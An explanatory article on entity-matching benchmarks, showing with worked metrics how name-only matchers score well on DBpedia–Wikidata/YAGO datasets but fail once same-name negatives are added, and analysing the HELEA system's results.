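# Name shortcuts in matching benchmarks: why name-based matchers score well on standard tests and fail when same-name negatives are added

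## Matching tasks, names and the scores used to grade them

Entity matching is the task of deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same thing. It comes up wherever people combine data from more than one source. For example, a statistics office looks for residents who filled in the census twice, or a bank checks its customers against a list of sanctioned people. A matcher is a program that makes or scores these decisions. A pair of items is positive if both refer to the same thing and negative if they don't.

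A shared name is often the best single piece of evidence for a match. In many benchmarks it is nearly all the evidence needed, because positive pairs almost always share a name and negative pairs almost never do. A program that compares only names therefore scores about as well as one that also weighs dates, places and relations. Their scores diverge once researchers add same-name negatives, which are negative pairs whose two items have the same name.

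Shakespeare's tragedy, Franco Zeffirelli's 1968 film and Sergei Prokofiev's ballet are different works that share the title *Romeo and Juliet*. Jang, Kim and Ko (2026) use this title in *HELEA* to illustrate how a matcher that relies on names can merge things that should stay separate.

### Graphs, records and mentions

Much of the research on matching concerns knowledge graphs. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. An edge and its two ends form a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, (Romeo and Juliet, author, William Shakespeare) is a triple about the play, and (Romeo and Juliet, director, Franco Zeffirelli) is a triple about the film. The object can also be a plain value, such as a date. The triples that contain an entity form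 its one-step neighbourhood, which research papers usually call its 1-hop neighbourhood. The film's neighbourhood includes its director, its lead actors Leonard Whiting and Olivia Hussey, and its year of release, while the ballet's includes its composer and choreographer.

Entity alignment means finding the nodes in two graphs that stand for the same thing. *A Benchmarking Study of Embedding-based Entity Alignment for Knowledge Graphs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Mount_Everest in DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, and Q513 in Wikidata, a graph edited by volunteers. The two identifiers have nothing in common, so a matcher has to use the names and the triples. Within each graph, different things with the same name have separate nodes, which *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020) treats as a main advantage of graphs over plain text. A matcher loses this distinction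 if it links a play in DBpedia to a film of the same name in Wikidata.

A database record is a row of fields with no graph around it, so matchers judge a pair of records by whether each field agrees. The standard method goes back to Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter in 1969. As *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes it, the matcher compares attributes such as name and age and calculates how much more likely the observed pattern of agreement is for a true match than for a non-match. Two cut-offs then divide the pairs into links, non-links and a middle group that a clerk reviews.

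Entity linking, the third form, matches a name in running text to an entry in a knowledge base. If a reviewer writes that Olivia Hussey is touching in *Romeo and Juliet*, the matcher has to find the right entry for that title. The title fits all three works, and only the actor's name shows that the reviewer means the film.

### Where the positives and negatives come from

A benchmark needs pairs with known answers, and positives (pairs that match) are easy to collect where someone has already recorded the links. Sun and colleagues built a widely used set of benchmarks from DBpedia, Wikidata and YAGO (a graph also derived from Wikipedia), with 15,000 or 100,000 entities each. They took their positives from the links between Wikipedia's language editions and from "owl:sameAs" statements, a standard way to declare that two identifiers refer to the same thing.

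Sun and colleagues observed that aligned entities usually have identical labels, because all three graphs draw mainly on Wikipedia. They deleted the labels as "tricky" features that would distort the evaluation. *An Industry Evaluation of Embedding-based Entity Alignment* (2020) objects that the deletion makes the data less like real alignment work, where names are available. Both complaints seem fair, since the test can be too easy with names but is less realistic without them. Jang and colleagues later ran matchers on two of these datasets with the names available.

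Nobody keeps a similar list of negatives, so benchmark builders usually draw them at random, pairing the play with an entry such as Mount Everest. In a ranking test, they don't need to draw negatives, because every entry in the candidate pool (the items the matcher must choose from) except the right one is a wrong answer.

Two random entries almost never share a name. Suppose a pool of 15,000 entries contains the play, the film and the ballet. The play has 14,999 wrong partners, two of which share its name, so a random draw produces a same-name negative about once in 7,500 tries. Most entries have no namesake in the pool at all. Sampling removes more namesakes. Sun and colleagues kept 15,000 of the 525,807 known matches between the English and French DBpedia, under 3%, so an entry's namesake was included only if it had a known match of its own and that match was kept. *Knowledge Graph Entity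 Alignment with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) makes the related criticism that the usual candidate pool leaves out entities that exist in only one of the two graphs, which makes the scores too optimistic.

People's names repeat more often than titles do, but they still rarely match by chance. Cleaton, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *A case study of using Splink*, searched the 2021 census of England and Wales for people who had returned two forms. First names agreed exactly in 78% of the confirmed duplicates and in about 0.15% of non-matching pairs.

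Same-name pairs make up a much larger share of the negatives that a working matcher has to reject than of negatives drawn at random. Comparing every record with every other is wasteful, so working systems first select pairs that have something in common, a step called blocking. Cleaton and colleagues used 42 blocking rules, which together produced about 3 billion candidate pairs. Their first rule required the same first and last name, so even the non-duplicate pairs it selected shared a name. They point out that a block of 10,000 people called J Smith would contain 49,995,000 pairs.

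A hard negative is a negative pair chosen because it looks like a positive, and same-name negatives are one kind. A hard positive is a true match whose two sides look different, for instance because one graph lists a ballet under its Russian title and the other does not.

### Scoring a ranking

Take two graphs, A and B, each with an entry for the play, the film and the ballet. That makes nine pairs, of which three are positive. Suppose a matcher gives them these scores (the numbers are invented):

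| | Play in B | Film in B | Ballet in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play in A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Film in A | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Ballet in A | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Each row is a query, and the three columns are its candidate pool. Hit@1, also written Hits@1, is the share of queries whose true match ranks first. The true matches for the play and the film rank first. The ballet's true match does not, because it scores 0.60 and the play scores 0.65. Hit@1 is therefore 2/3, or 0.67. The more general Hits@k is the share of queries whose true match ranks in the first k places.

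Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, also gives credit for near misses. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its true match, and MRR is the average of these scores. If three true matches are ranked 1, 1 and 2, MRR is (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3 = 0.83. Averaging the raw ranks would be simpler, but one true match ranked 5,000th would outweigh hundreds of good results. *Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods for Entity Alignment* (2022) lists this sensitivity to outliers as the drawback of the average rank. Hits@K and MRR remain the usual measures for alignment, and *Debate to Align* (2026) describes them as standard and reports both.

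Both scores depend heavily on which candidates are in the pool. Researchers run a name-only baseline, a matcher that uses only the names, to measure how well matching works with names alone. On the grid above, it gives all nine pairs the same score, so it picks the right candidate by chance, one time in three. If Mount Everest and Boston replace the film and the ballet in both graphs, the same baseline gets a Hit@1 of 1.0.

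### Scoring yes-or-no decisions

Merging two databases requires a yes or no for each pair, not just an ordering. Matchers usually apply a decision threshold, a single score above which every pair gets a yes. Four counts describe the result. True positives (TP) are positive pairs that get a yes, and false negatives (FN) are positive pairs that get a no. False positives (FP) are negative pairs that get a yes, and true negatives (TN) are negative pairs that get a no.

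- Precision = TP/(TP + FP), the share of yes answers that are right.
- Recall = TP/(TP + FN), the share of positive pairs that the matcher finds.
- Specificity = TN/(TN + FP), the share of negative pairs that it rejects.
- F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so neither one can make up for a collapse in the other.

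With a threshold of 0.68, four of the nine pairs get a yes: the play with the play, the film with the film, and the two pairs that mix up the play and the film. Precision is 2/4. The matcher misses the ballet, so recall is 2/3. It rejects four of the six negatives, for a specificity of 4/6, and F1 is 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 0.57. Other thresholds give quite different results from the same scores:

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Specificity |
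|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.58 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Hit@1 is 0.67 at every threshold because it does not depend on one. The same matcher can therefore do well on a ranking score and badly on F1, or the reverse.

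The first and last rows have the same F1, although the matcher makes a single, correct match at 0.90 and declares everything to be the same work at 0.20. F1 does not reflect the difference because its formula leaves out true negatives. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) consider this a fatal flaw when choosing a "judge", a program or person that labels the outputs of language models. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which is 0.67 for the first row and 0.50 for the last.

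In one case from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 outputs violate a policy. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has the higher F1 (0.47 against 0.45) and A the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different models produce violations, and A is better for that. B might well suit a registry that can never undo a wrong merge, because it raises fewer false alarms.

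F1 also depends on the share of positive pairs in the test. A matcher that finds 90% of positives and rejects 90% of negatives has an F1 of 0.90 when the test has equal numbers of each. When only one pair in ten is positive, the same matcher produces as many false positives as true positives, and its F1 falls to 0.64.

### The always-yes floor

The last row of the table is an instance of a general rule. Suppose a test has n pairs and a share p of them is positive. A matcher that answers yes to everything has pn true positives, (1 − p)n false positives and no false negatives. Its F1 is therefore

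2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p/(1 + p).

| Share of positives, p | Precision | Recall | F1 from always answering yes | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

This value is the always-yes floor, the score a matcher gets by answering yes to every pair. A poor matcher can still score below it. On a test where 77% of the pairs are positive, the floor is an F1 of 0.87, so a score that sounds good can be reached there without any skill.

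Matchers also end up at the floor unintentionally. Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a separate set of pairs. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) works out what this does when the scores carry no information. Let n be the total number of pairs, a the number of positive pairs, b their share of the total and c the number of pairs that get a yes. On average, a share b of the yes answers will be right, so the expected number of true positives is bc and the expected F1 is 2bc/(a + c). This grows with c, so the best policy is to answer yes to every pair. Then c = n and a = bn, and the expected F1 is 2b/(1 + b), which is the floor. A matcher that cannot separate same-name negatives from positives will therefore tend to merge everything once someone tunes its threshold for F1.

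### When a name becomes a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. Their toy example is a small neural network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers move the shapes, its accuracy falls to chance because it learned positions instead of shapes.

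Test data drawn from the same source as the training data, by the same procedure, are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Test data that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution (o.o.d.). In the toy example, shape, position and the number of white pixels (stars are larger than moons) all give the right answer on i.i.d. data, so an i.i.d. score cannot be used to tell which of them the network uses. Likewise, when a benchmark's negatives are random, names and neighbourhoods both give the right answer, and the score cannot be used to tell which one a matcher relies on. When same-name negatives are added, matching by name and matching by neighbourhood give different answers.

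Names are still a useful cue, and probabilistic record linkage measures how useful. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to Splink, the open-source linkage software that Cleaton and colleagues used, defines m as the probability that a field agrees when two records match and u as the probability that it agrees when they do not. The weight of the evidence is log2(m/u). For an exact match on first name in the census, the weight is about 9, which multiplies the odds of a true match by roughly 520. But two random census records are so unlikely to belong to the same person that this increase is far from enough to establish a match. Splink adds weights for date of birth, postcode and other fields, and gives less weight to agreement on a common name such as Smith.

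A matcher that relies heavily on names may therefore be doing its job well, at least on data where namesakes are rare. But its score alone is not evidence that it does anything more, such as comparing the relations around two entities. Geirhos and colleagues warn against confusing performance on a dataset with the ability the dataset was meant to measure. They recommend running baselines that lack the intended features, as the name-only baseline does, to see whether these do surprisingly well.

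They also require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution, and same-name negatives do not always meet that condition. John Cranko's 1962 ballet and Kenneth MacMillan's 1965 ballet are both called *Romeo and Juliet*, and both use Prokofiev's score. If the two entries list only the title and the composer, neither a matcher nor a person can tell them apart.

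## Aligning DBpedia with Wikidata and YAGO once same-name negatives are added

Jang and colleagues tested their alignment system, HELEA, on two of the datasets that Sun and colleagues sampled in 2020. DW-15K pairs 15,000 entities in DBpedia with their counterparts in Wikidata, and DY-15K does the same for DBpedia and YAGO. Jang and colleagues then built a harder test for each pair of graphs, in which nearly every negative pair shares a name. Matchers that use only names do well on the original datasets but fail on the new tests. A few counts of shared names are enough to predict this failure, and they also point to a weakness in one of the new tests.

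### Names in the original datasets

Sun and colleagues deleted the entity labels, but Jang and colleagues restore them for the matchers to use. In DW-15K, 12,257 of the 15,000 positive pairs (81.71%) have identical names. In DY-15K, all but 12 of the 15,000 do (99.92%), because DBpedia and YAGO both take their labels from Wikipedia titles.

The simplest baseline, string matching, picks the candidate with the same name as the query. Its Hits@1 is 0.825 on DW-15K and 0.999 on DY-15K, close to the name overlap on each dataset. Its Hits@5 and Hits@10 on DW-15K are also 0.825, which suggests that the candidate pool contains hardly any namesakes. If there were many, some true matches would lose a tie with a namesake and rank second or third, so Hits@5 would be higher than Hits@1.

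A name-only bi-encoder is a more flexible baseline. This neural network turns each name into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. The matcher compares two names by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical names and lower for different ones. Because it can recognise near-matches, it raises Hit@1 on DW-15K to 0.899, and it scores 0.993 on DY-15K.

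HELEA reads the triples around each entity as well as its name, and scores 0.993 on DW-15K, so the triples and its other components add about nine points over names alone. On DY-15K it scores 0.992, slightly less than plain string matching. UniEA, a trained graph-embedding model from 2025, scores 0.760 there. Anyone who chose a method by its DY-15K score would choose string matching. Jang and colleagues warn against reading these scores as a measure of relational understanding.

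Other alignment tests have the same problem. *An Industry Evaluation of Embedding-based Entity Alignment* criticises a set of tests built from fan wikis, one of which aligns a general Star Wars wiki with a wiki about a Star Wars game. Names within a single fictional world are rarely ambiguous, so a shared name is strong evidence of a match.

### Building the same-name tests

Jang and colleagues searched the full graphs for negatives with shared names. They extracted each entity's one-step neighbourhood from the published data files, cleaned the results and grouped the entities by normalised name.

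Normalising removes differences in how a name is written that don't affect what it refers to. The procedure in *An Industry Evaluation*, for instance, converts letters to lower case, replaces dashes and underscores with spaces and deletes punctuation, so "Romeo_and_Juliet" and "Romeo and Juliet" count as the same name. When more than one entity has the same normalised name, as with the various people called Jim Jones, the result is a name collision. Any two of these entities that stand for different things make a same-name negative.

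It can be hard to know whether two entries with the same name stand for different things. If nobody has linked a play's DBpedia entry to its Wikidata entry, the two look like a same-name negative although they are a true match. A test with many such errors would penalise matchers for right answers, so the candidate negatives need cleaning. Jang and colleagues describe the resulting benchmarks as quality-controlled. They also removed the benchmark pairs from HELEA's training data.

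The two tests are DW-HN29K and DY-HN27K. "HN" stands for hard negatives, and the number gives the size in thousands of pairs.

| Test | Positives | Positives that share a name | Negatives | Negatives that share a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW-15K | 15,000 | 12,257 (81.71%) | random | not counted |
| DW-HN29K | 14,718 | 12,065 (81.97%) | 15,000 | 14,861 (99.07%) |
| DY-15K | 15,000 | 14,988 (99.92%) | random | not counted |
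| DY-HN27K | 12,635 | 12,635 (100%) | 15,000 | 15,000 (100%) |

Name overlap among the positives barely changes. What changes is the overlap among the negatives, which rises from almost nothing to almost everything.

The task also changes, from ranking candidates in the original datasets to deciding in the new ones whether each pair is a match. Jang and colleagues choose the decision threshold that gives the highest F1 on 10,000 pairs held out from the training data, then apply it unchanged to the benchmark.

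### Deriving the collapse from the counts

String matching gives a yes to every pair with identical names, so the table above determines its result on DW-HN29K. It has 12,065 true positives and 14,861 false positives. It misses the other 2,653 positives and correctly rejects 139 negatives. From these counts:

- Precision = 12,065/26,926 = 0.448
- Recall = 12,065/14,718 = 0.820
- F1 = 24,130/41,644 = 0.579
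- Accuracy, the share of all pairs with a right answer, = 12,204/29,718 = 0.411

Jang and colleagues report the same F1, 0.579. Recall is almost the same as the matcher's Hit@1 on DW-15K, since the matcher finds the same kind of match in both tests. Precision falls sharply because the negative pairs now share names too. A matcher that answered yes to every pair would get a higher F1, 0.662.

The name-only bi-encoder scores close to that floor, with an F1 of about 0.66, because it gives all 26,926 same-name pairs the top score of 1. Any threshold that accepts one of them accepts them all. Of the 2,792 pairs with different names, 2,653 are positive, so lowering the threshold to include these pairs raises F1, and a threshold tuned for F1 drops until the matcher accepts nearly every pair. No matcher that gives all identical names the same top score can exceed an F1 of 29,436/44,297 = 0.665, which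 it would reach by also accepting all 2,653 different-name positives and none of the 139 different-name negatives.

Using evidence besides names does not guarantee a better result. BERT-INT, an older model that also uses descriptions and neighbouring triples, scores near the minimum on DW-HN29K, although it still ranks the true match first for 93% of queries in a pool that includes the namesakes.

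On DY-HN27K, all 27,635 pairs have identical names. String matching labels every pair a match, so its F1 equals the always-yes floor of 25,270/40,270 = 0.627. The bi-encoder gives every pair the same score, so it can do no better. Names could in principle still help distinguish positives from negatives, for example if the negatives had more common names, but the design limits this because each negative has the same name as a positive in the test. An F1 well above 0.627 must therefore come almost entirely from the triples.

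### In DW-HN29K, different names signal a match

DW-HN29K does not neutralise names in this way. Names differ in about 18% of its positives but under 1% of its negatives. A difference in names is therefore strong evidence for a match, rather than against one as in ordinary data, and a matcher could do fairly well by learning the opposite of the usual rule.

| Rule | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
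|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if the names are the same | 12,065 | 14,861 | 2,653 | 139 | 0.448 | 0.820 | 0.579 | 0.411 |
| Always yes | 14,718 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.495 |
| Yes if the names differ | 2,653 | 139 | 12,065 | 14,861 | 0.950 | 0.180 | 0.303 | 0.589 |

The rule "yes if the names differ" has a precision of 95% and an accuracy of 59%. Its accuracy is the highest of the three, but its F1 is the lowest because it finds so few positives, so someone who looked only at F1 would miss that the name cue is reversed. On DW-HN29K, a matcher with access to names should therefore beat 59% accuracy, rather than the 50% of a coin toss.

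The similarity scores show the same reversal. Jang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.9999 for same-name negatives and 0.9608 for true positives, and conclude that the gap is too small for a reliable threshold. The gap is also in the wrong direction, since the negatives score higher than the positives.

Both figures are roughly what names alone would produce. If the 82% of positives with identical names score 1 and the other 18% score 0.78 on average, the average for all positives is 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.78, or 0.96. A trained encoder that also uses triples must produce a wider spread of scores, because its best threshold on the held-out pairs is only 0.32.

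HELEA's high scores on DW-HN29K do not seem to depend on the reversed cue, since the full system does just as well with the names hidden (F1 0.972). But a matcher trained on pairs with the same imbalance could learn the cue, and its F1 would then overstate how well it compares triples.

This problem has two simple remedies. One is to score only the 26,926 pairs with identical names, which makes the test resemble DY-HN27K but removes the hard positives. The other keeps the hard positives and replaces about 2,600 of the same-name negatives with negatives whose names differ, so that 18% of each class has different names. The new negatives should have similar names, such as two films in one series, because if the names were random, a matcher could separate these negatives from the different-name positives by checking whether the names were close.

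### Negatives from within one graph

Besides names, the source graphs of a pair's entries could reveal its label. A positive pair in an alignment test has one entry from each graph. If many negatives had both entries from the same graph, a matcher could identify those negatives without comparing the entities.

An entry's source would be easy to recognise from its vocabulary. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicate Importance Estimation and Decoupled Rationale-Score Distillation for Entity Alignment*, point out that two graphs typically use different names for their relations, such as "employer_of" and "worksFor". The vocabularies also differ in size. In the sparser version of the DBpedia–YAGO dataset from Sun and colleagues, the DBpedia side has 165 relations and 257 attributes, while the YAGO side has 28 and 35. A matcher could learn to accept pairs whose entries use different vocabularies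 and reject pairs whose entries use the same one.

The training data for HELEA have this imbalance. Jang and colleagues count the same-name negatives they found by source:

| Source of the two entries | Same-name negatives |
|---|---|
| Wikidata and Wikidata | 2,220,511 |
| DBpedia and DBpedia | 1,378,235 |
| DBpedia and Wikidata | 2,701 |
| YAGO and YAGO | 455,050 |
| DBpedia and YAGO | 88,566 |

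DW-Train, the training set for DBpedia and Wikidata, has 3,087,857 negatives. At most 2,701 of them pair entries across the two graphs, so at least 99.9% pair entries within one graph. In DY-Train, the corresponding set for DBpedia and YAGO, the share is 84%.

This comes from how the pairs were mined, not from a shortage of namesakes across graphs. Suppose k different things share a name and each has an entry in both graphs. Of the k² pairs across the graphs, k are positive and k(k − 1) are negative. Each graph also contains k(k − 1)/2 negative pairs, which makes k(k − 1) for the two graphs together. For example, the play, film and ballet called *Romeo and Juliet* give six negatives across the graphs and six within them. A full count should therefore give similar numbers of both, at least where the two graphs cover the same things.

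Negatives from within one graph have more reliable labels. Kim and colleagues make the common assumption that each entity appears only once in a graph. If that holds, two entries in Wikidata always refer to different things, so a missing link can't make a negative label wrong.

It is unclear from the counts how many of the 15,000 negatives in DW-HN29K are pairs across the two graphs and how many are pairs within one graph. If they were drawn from the same pool as the training pairs, at most 2,701 are across graphs, so at least 12,299 (82%) are within one. But if the 2,701 are only the pairs left over after the test negatives were removed, all 15,000 could be across graphs. For DY-HN27K, the 88,566 pairs across graphs would be enough to supply all 15,000 negatives.

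Anyone with the files can answer the question by checking which graph each identifier belongs to. The project's repository is inconsistent about whether those files are available. Jang and colleagues link to a download page for the benchmark near the top, but further down they write that the benchmark files will follow once the paper is accepted.

Even if the test has this flaw, HELEA's first stage probably could not exploit it. That stage compares the vectors of two entries, and Jang and colleagues describe a single encoder for both. Let m be the average vector of the DBpedia entries and n the average vector of the Wikidata entries. The squared distance between them, |m − n|², cannot be negative, so m·m + n·n is at least 2m·n. Pairs from the same graph therefore score, on average, at least as high as pairs from different graphs. To exploit the flaw, the encoder would have to learn a general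 preference for pairs from different graphs, which a single encoder cannot do.

HELEA's second stage, a language model, is not trained on the pairs, so it cannot learn the cue from them. It could still benefit in another way, because two politicians are easier to tell apart when both entries list a "party" than when one graph uses a different word.

The risk is greater for classifiers trained directly on pairs. For example, Kim and colleagues join the two entries' vectors and pass them to a small network that can learn any combination of features, including the rule that entries with the same vocabulary don't match. Their own data don't have this problem because every pair, positive or negative, contains entries from different graphs.

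Benchmark builders can make reliably labeled negatives across graphs by taking two DBpedia entries with the same name, such as the film and the ballet, and replacing the ballet with its linked Wikidata entry. If the link is correct and DBpedia has no duplicates, the film in DBpedia and the ballet in Wikidata must be different works.

### How neighbouring triples restore the scores

HELEA works in two stages. The first is a retriever, a small language encoder (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) that turns an entity's name, followed by its one-step triples, into a vector. The encoder takes at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and drops any text beyond that. Wikidata entities have 28.53 triples on average, which leaves about nine tokens per triple.

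In the second stage, a much larger language model, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, reranks the ten candidates with the highest cosines. It sees the query and all ten candidates with their names, triples and retriever scores, and gives each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues chose ten because the true match is among the first ten for 99.5% of queries on DW-15K. The final score is a weighted average,

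score = α × (retriever score) + (1 − α) × (language model's confidence).

They set α to 0.75 for ranking on the original datasets, where the retriever already does well, and to 0.25 on the same-name tests.

| Matcher | DW-15K Hit@1 | DW-HN29K F1 | DY-15K Hit@1 | DY-HN27K F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.825 | 0.579 | 0.999 | 0.627 |
| Name-only bi-encoder | 0.899 | about 0.66 | 0.993 | 0.627 |
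| HELEA, retriever only | 0.987 | 0.853 | 0.992 | 0.719 |
| HELEA, both stages | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.931 |

(The F1 scores of 0.627 follow from the counts above.)

On DW-HN29K, the retriever raises F1 from about 0.66 to 0.853, and the language model raises it further to 0.967. String matching gets 17,514 pairs wrong and the retriever about 4,600. With an F1 of 0.967, the language model can get at most about 1,000 wrong.

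DY-HN27K is harder for the retriever. YAGO has only 8.79 triples per entity, so the retriever has less information besides a name that is identical in every pair. The language model makes up most of the difference, adding 21.2 points.

That figure is uncertain because the repository gives the retriever an F1 of 0.638 on DY-HN27K, while the paper gives 0.719. The paper's figure is a modest improvement on the floor of 0.627, but 0.638 is barely above it and would mean that the encoder had learned almost nothing useful for this test. The gain from the language model would then be 29.4 points. Other discrepancies are minor. The repository has 0.932 instead of 0.931 for the full system on DY-HN27K, and 0.989 instead of 0.992 for the retriever's Hit@1 on DY-15K. The figures for DBpedia and Wikidata agree.

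The threshold may also contribute to the retriever's poor result. Jang and colleagues tuned it on held-out pairs from DY-Train, where about 73% of pairs are positive, but only 46% of DY-HN27K is positive. They acknowledge that this difference may bias the matcher towards answering yes. The high share of positives also inflates the scores on the held-out pairs. The retriever's F1 there is 0.902, but always answering yes would score 0.84.

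Other combinations of language model and triples also do well, so the recovery does not depend on one particular model or prompt. ChatEA, which questions a language model about two entities over several rounds, has an F1 of 0.915 on DW-HN29K and 0.920 on DY-HN27K without training on same-name negatives. When Jang and colleagues replaced Gemma with GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, HELEA's best scores were 0.940 and 0.892.

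The set-up probably makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The prompt warns the language model that entities with identical names can be completely different things, and tells it to use the relations to distinguish them. The model is also given ten candidates at once, so if the true match is among them, it can compare that candidate with the namesake and favour it, which a matcher given one pair at a time can't do.

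The full system's score also depends on which pairs it is tested on. Its F1 is 0.881 on the 10,000 pairs held out from DW-Train, more than eight points lower than on the benchmark. The training data may contain more labelling errors, but the quality control that removed errors from the benchmark may also have removed difficult pairs.

DBpedia and Wikidata are also public, and a large language model's training data probably covered many of the people and works in them. Kim and colleagues, two of whom also worked on HELEA, argue that aligners based on language models depend heavily on such general knowledge and perform poorly on relations specific to one field. They tested GPT-oss-120B on 5,000 pairs from private graphs about films, music, companies and people. Half the pairs were positive, so answering yes to every pair would give an F1 of 0.667. With only a prompt, the model had an F1 of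 0.818, and its precision and recall imply that it wrongly merged 31% of the negatives.

The same model reached 0.940 on DW-HN29K as part of HELEA. The comparison is rough, because Kim and colleagues gave the model one pair at a time, kept only the ten most informative types of relation and did not restrict the test to shared names. It is still a reason not to expect 0.967 on a company's own data.

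One of their examples shows how hard it can be to classify a same-name pair even with the triples available. Two entries are called "Memories", one for Maroon 5's 2019 recording and the other for a 2023 cover by the singer J.Fla. The dataset labels them "different". Without the label, the model wrote that the composers overlapped, treated the two as the same musical work and gave a similarity of 0.78. When Kim and colleagues showed it the label and asked for a justification, it wrote that the composers were completely different and lowered the score to 0.22. Whether the pair is a match depends on whether an entry stands for a composition or a recording, which the triples alone don't show.

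### How much training on same-name negatives adds

The retriever's improvement over names alone could come from the triples it reads or from the same-name negatives in its training data. To separate these effects, Jang and colleagues trained one version on 1.1 million positive pairs and another on 1.1 million pairs from DW-Train, which contains both positive and negative pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy on DW-HN29K | F1 on DW-HN29K |
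|---|---|---|---|
| Positive pairs only | 1.1 million | 0.845 | 0.849 |
| 20% of DW-Train | 1.1 million | 0.869 | 0.877 |
| 60% of DW-Train | 3.3 million | 0.871 | 0.876 |
| All of DW-Train | 5.6 million | 0.868 | 0.876 |

Training with same-name negatives raises F1 by 2.8 points, from 0.849 to 0.877, and using five times as much data brings no further improvement. Jang and colleagues conclude that hard negatives drive the gain, not the volume of data. The results support this, but the gain is small compared with the lead of almost 19 points that the encoder already has over the name-only bi-encoder when trained only on positives.

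That version never saw a labelled negative, yet its training still involved wrong answers. The training method, InfoNCE, takes a batch of pairs and rewards the encoder when each entity is closer to its own partner than to the other entities in the batch. For an entity a with partner b, the loss is

−log [exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(a, bⱼ)/τ)],

where s is the similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over all the candidates bⱼ in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the closest wrong answers count. With batches of 512, each entity has 511 wrong partners. They are effectively random, so they rarely share its name, and for most pairs the encoder could keep the loss low with names alone. The positives whose names differ are a likely reason why it learned to use the triples anyway.

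Even the 2.8-point difference is uncertain. The retriever trained on all of DW-Train has an F1 of 0.876 in this comparison but 0.853 in the main results, where it is only 0.4 points above the version trained on positives. A different threshold could explain the discrepancy.

However, the experiment may understate what same-name negatives can do. Jang and colleagues leave for future work a loss designed for hard negatives and batches that deliberately include namesakes. With such batches, the encoder would have to separate the film from the ballet without help from the name, while learning to match the film to its counterpart.

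## How one model can rank well and decide badly

Hit@1 and F1 can rank the same two matchers in opposite order. Jang and colleagues scored several matchers on DW-HN29K by both metrics. BERT-INT has a higher Hit@1 than HLMEA (0.934 versus 0.669) but a lower F1 (0.688 versus 0.858).

### BERT-INT and HLMEA on the same data

For the F1 test, the matcher labels each of the 29,718 pairs a match or a non-match. For the ranking test, Jang and colleagues put an entry from every pair into one candidate pool. Each positive pair supplies a query, and the matcher ranks the query's true match against at least one namesake and thousands of unrelated entries.

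BERT-INT, a 2020 model from Tang and colleagues, uses the language model BERT to compare two entities' names, descriptions and surrounding triples, and combines these comparisons into a score. According to Jang and colleagues, name similarity dominates this score, so a pair of entries both called *Romeo and Juliet* gets nearly the same score whatever their triples contain. The model's F1 started near 0.662, which is what a matcher would get by always answering yes, and further training on same-name negatives raised it by less than 0.03.

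HLMEA, a 2025 system from Jin and colleagues, combines several language models. It filters the candidates in stages and then selects a match from those that remain.

| Matcher | Hit@1 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-INT | 0.934 | 0.557 | 0.901 | 0.688 | 70% |
| SelfKG | 0.897 | 0.692 | 0.812 | 0.747 | 35% |
| HLMEA | 0.669 | 0.819 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 20% |
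| HELEA, retriever only | 0.949 | 0.815 | 0.895 | 0.853 | 20% |
| HELEA, both stages | 0.959 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.967 | 3% |

(The last column follows from precision, recall and the number of pairs.)

BERT-INT and HLMEA both find 90% of the positive pairs, so their difference in F1 comes entirely from the negatives. BERT-INT wrongly accepts about 10,500 of the 15,000 negatives, and HLMEA about 2,900. SelfKG, an embedding model from 2022, is between them on both metrics, so the two metrics rank the three models in opposite orders. However, SelfKG's two scores come from different programs, because Jang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on its vectors for the yes-or-no test.

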